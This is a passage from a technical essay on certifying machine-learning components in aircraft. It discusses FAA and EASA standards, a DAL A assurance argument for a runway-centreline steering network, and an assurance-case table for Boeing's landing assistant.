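According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ARP6983/ED-324 concentrates more on the development process than on the finished network. In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed characteristics it expects developers to turn into requirements: the model's precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of data. A verifier can give direct evidence on sensitivity and on behaviour within a stated region. Evidence for the others depends mainly on data and statistics.

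The FAA report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reviews verification methods, run-time assurance and plans for handling failures. It concludes that safety-critical use will require significant advances in assurance and certification, and recommends new standards specific to AI. Although the report was published in June, the work ended in September 2024, so that conclusion predates the latest verification tools, but faster tools would not supply the missing standards.

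### Arguing for a DAL A network

In their FAA-sponsored report of July 2026, Paul and colleagues tried a harder case, the hypothetical system that steers an aircraft towards the runway centreline after touchdown. They assumed DAL A, which is above the draft standard's limit, to test their method more rigorously. The report is research and does not represent FAA policy.

Each of the three cameras feeds its own network. An input filter is supposed to reject images unlike the training data, and the network then estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to the runway. A flight management system compares the three results and sends commands to the autopilot.

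Paul and colleagues identified failures at three levels:

| Level | Failure conditions |
|---|---|
| Whole system | No steering; incorrect steering |
| Camera channels combined | No correction data; dangerously misleading data |
| Single network | Wrong output after ordinary image disturbances; no output because the filter rejects an unfamiliar image |

They rated all four failures at the upper two levels as catastrophic. They also counted a wrong answer to a valid but previously unseen image as a failure condition, even though developers expect any network to make some errors.

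For evidence about accuracy, they used existing networks trained on simulated images of one runway at Grant County airport, all taken from a camera on the right wing. The numbers below are combined squared errors for distance and heading, so lower is better:

| Test images | Trained on afternoon images | Trained on the same conditions as the test | Trained on all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3.9 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
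| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Overcast | 3.3 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Night | 68.9 | 21.6 | 15.7 |

Paul and colleagues chose the network trained on all conditions. They describe its night performance as an order of magnitude worse, but its error at night is about four to six times the daytime error, which is still a serious problem for a DAL A system. The input filter would probably not help, because the training data includes night images, so it would treat them as normal. Having three cameras would probably not help either, because all of them would be in the dark at once. Developers could exclude night landings from the ODD or find a sensor that works better in the dark.

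To argue that the network is safe, Paul and colleagues use the Overarching Properties, an approach that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing software standards. A developer must show that the product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the product to do.
- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements in the foreseeable operating conditions.
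- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

The Intent argument requires correct, complete and verifiable requirements, and training data that suit the operating conditions. Paul and colleagues' own example would not meet this standard if it were applied strictly. Its top requirement is that the system must calculate the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline, but it does not mention distance from the centreline. An aircraft rolling parallel to the centreline but 15 metres to one side would have an angle of zero. The requirement also gives no permitted error. Paul and colleagues offer these requirements only as illustrations, but the omission shows how easily even a short list can have a gap.

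To show Correctness, developers must verify both the trained network and the version on the aircraft, using data that was not used in development. This prevents developers from tuning the network to its final test, but it does not make the test realistic. If both sets of images come from the same simulator, they can contain the same errors.

Innocuity is the hardest to show, because a network has no separate parts that reviewers could check against the requirements. Paul and colleagues therefore argue by contradiction. If developers have identified every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable effect, and a requirement on the network or on a later component deals with each one, then nothing in the network can cause such an effect.

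The logic is valid, but the conclusion depends on the list of failures being complete. Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is hard to prove mathematically that such a list includes every possible failure condition for a non-deterministic system in the real world. An assessor who doubts that the list is complete could therefore accept the reasoning but reject the conclusion.

One of their safeguards requires the flight management system to announce a failure when all three channels disagree for ten cycles in a row. If two networks make the same mistake, they agree with each other and the condition is never met. The requirement also lacks a cycle time, which it must specify because the delay depends on it. At one cycle per second, the rate at which the training images were collected, an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second would travel about 300 metres before the announcement.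 A real system would probably run faster.

### Where Boeing's two networks fit

The rules treat Boeing's two small networks very differently, mainly because of how Boeing trained them:

| | Landing assistant | Avoidance controller |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Supervised, from labelled snapshots | Reinforcement learning |
| First version of ARP6983/ED-324 | Eligible at DAL C or below | Excluded |
| EASA's initial limits | Eligible at DAL C or below | Excluded |
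| EASA's June 2026 draft | Within its scope | Within its scope, as a new addition |
| Arguments by Paul and colleagues | Apply | Need adapting |

A developer might try to get around the exclusion by recording the avoidance controller's turns and training a second network to copy them. The copy would technically be a supervised network, but its labels would include the wrong turns that Marabou found, so the developer would still have to show that the original controller's decisions were right.

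The first standard covers the landing assistant's type of training, but the assistant's severity rating could rule it out. In the illustrative hazard assessment, a late go-around is catastrophic even with an attentive pilot, which requires DAL B on a Grand Caravan. Conventional software could address this by blocking the assistant's command once a go-around is no longer safe. With a pilot aboard, the worst remaining failure would then be a missed conflict, which is rated hazardous and requires DAL C. The blocking software would need DAL B and reliable measurements of height, speed and remaining runway.

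A regulator might not accept this division. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA does not allow a lower assurance level simply because the learned component is part of a larger system. The developer would therefore have to show that the blocking software prevents the catastrophic failure. Without a pilot, a missed conflict is also catastrophic, and the assistant would need an independent way to detect vehicles before DAL C became plausible.

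EASA's draft may eventually offer another option. According to mefby's summary, a system that clearly makes flying safer overall could have its assurance level reduced by one, except for the most catastrophic failures.

### An assurance case for the landing assistant

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a main safety claim to supporting claims and their evidence. Here, the main claim would be that the assistant is acceptably safe for landing a Grand Caravan with a pilot aboard. The sketch below uses only published evidence, and Boeing may have more.

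| Supporting claim | Status | Evidence or gap |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD and hazards are complete | Missing | The only versions here are illustrative |
| A sensor supplies each vehicle's position, heading and speed | Missing | Kouvaros and colleagues name no such sensor |
| Real vehicles move like the simulated ones | Assumed | It needs recordings of vehicles at small airports |
| The training labels represent the right decisions | Assumed | They record how each simulated run ended |
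| The network classifies simulated snapshots correctly | Tested, weakly | It was right on 100 snapshots, but the researchers selected them for that reason |
| Small input errors do not change the decision | Proved for 95 of 100 snapshots | Venus found counterexamples near the other five at ε = 1.5 |
| The assistant rejects every landing with a vehicle stopped on the runway | Missing | The region rule exists, but needs a verifier run |
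| The assistant continues when the runway is clear | Missing | This also needs a region rule and a proof |
| It misses no more than one conflict in 10,000 | Missing | About 30,000 independent conflicts without a miss would support this |
| A go-around clears the vehicle | Assumed | It depends on height, speed and when the climb begins |
| Repeated decisions keep the aircraft safe and let it land | Missing | This needs closed-loop verification |
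| The flight computer reproduces the verified network | Missing | Conventional analysis and tests could show this |
| The verifier's proofs are correct | Assumed | An independent proof checker would help |
| The pilot catches some of the missed conflicts | Assumed | This needs trials with pilots |

Some of the gaps would be fairly easy to fill. Current verifiers could probably determine whether the network satisfies the two region rules, and Boeing's lightweight simulator could generate 30,000 new conflicts. But if the verifier found a counterexample or the network missed too many conflicts, Boeing would have to retrain the network and repeat the earlier checks.

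The case for certification should start with the sensor, because its accuracy determines how large an input error the proofs have to cover. If the sensor can misplace a truck by five metres, the existing proofs at ε = 1.5 cover too small an error, assuming the position inputs are in metres. If it sometimes fails to detect the truck, the network receives no inputs to score, and proofs about the network's outputs don't cover that failure.
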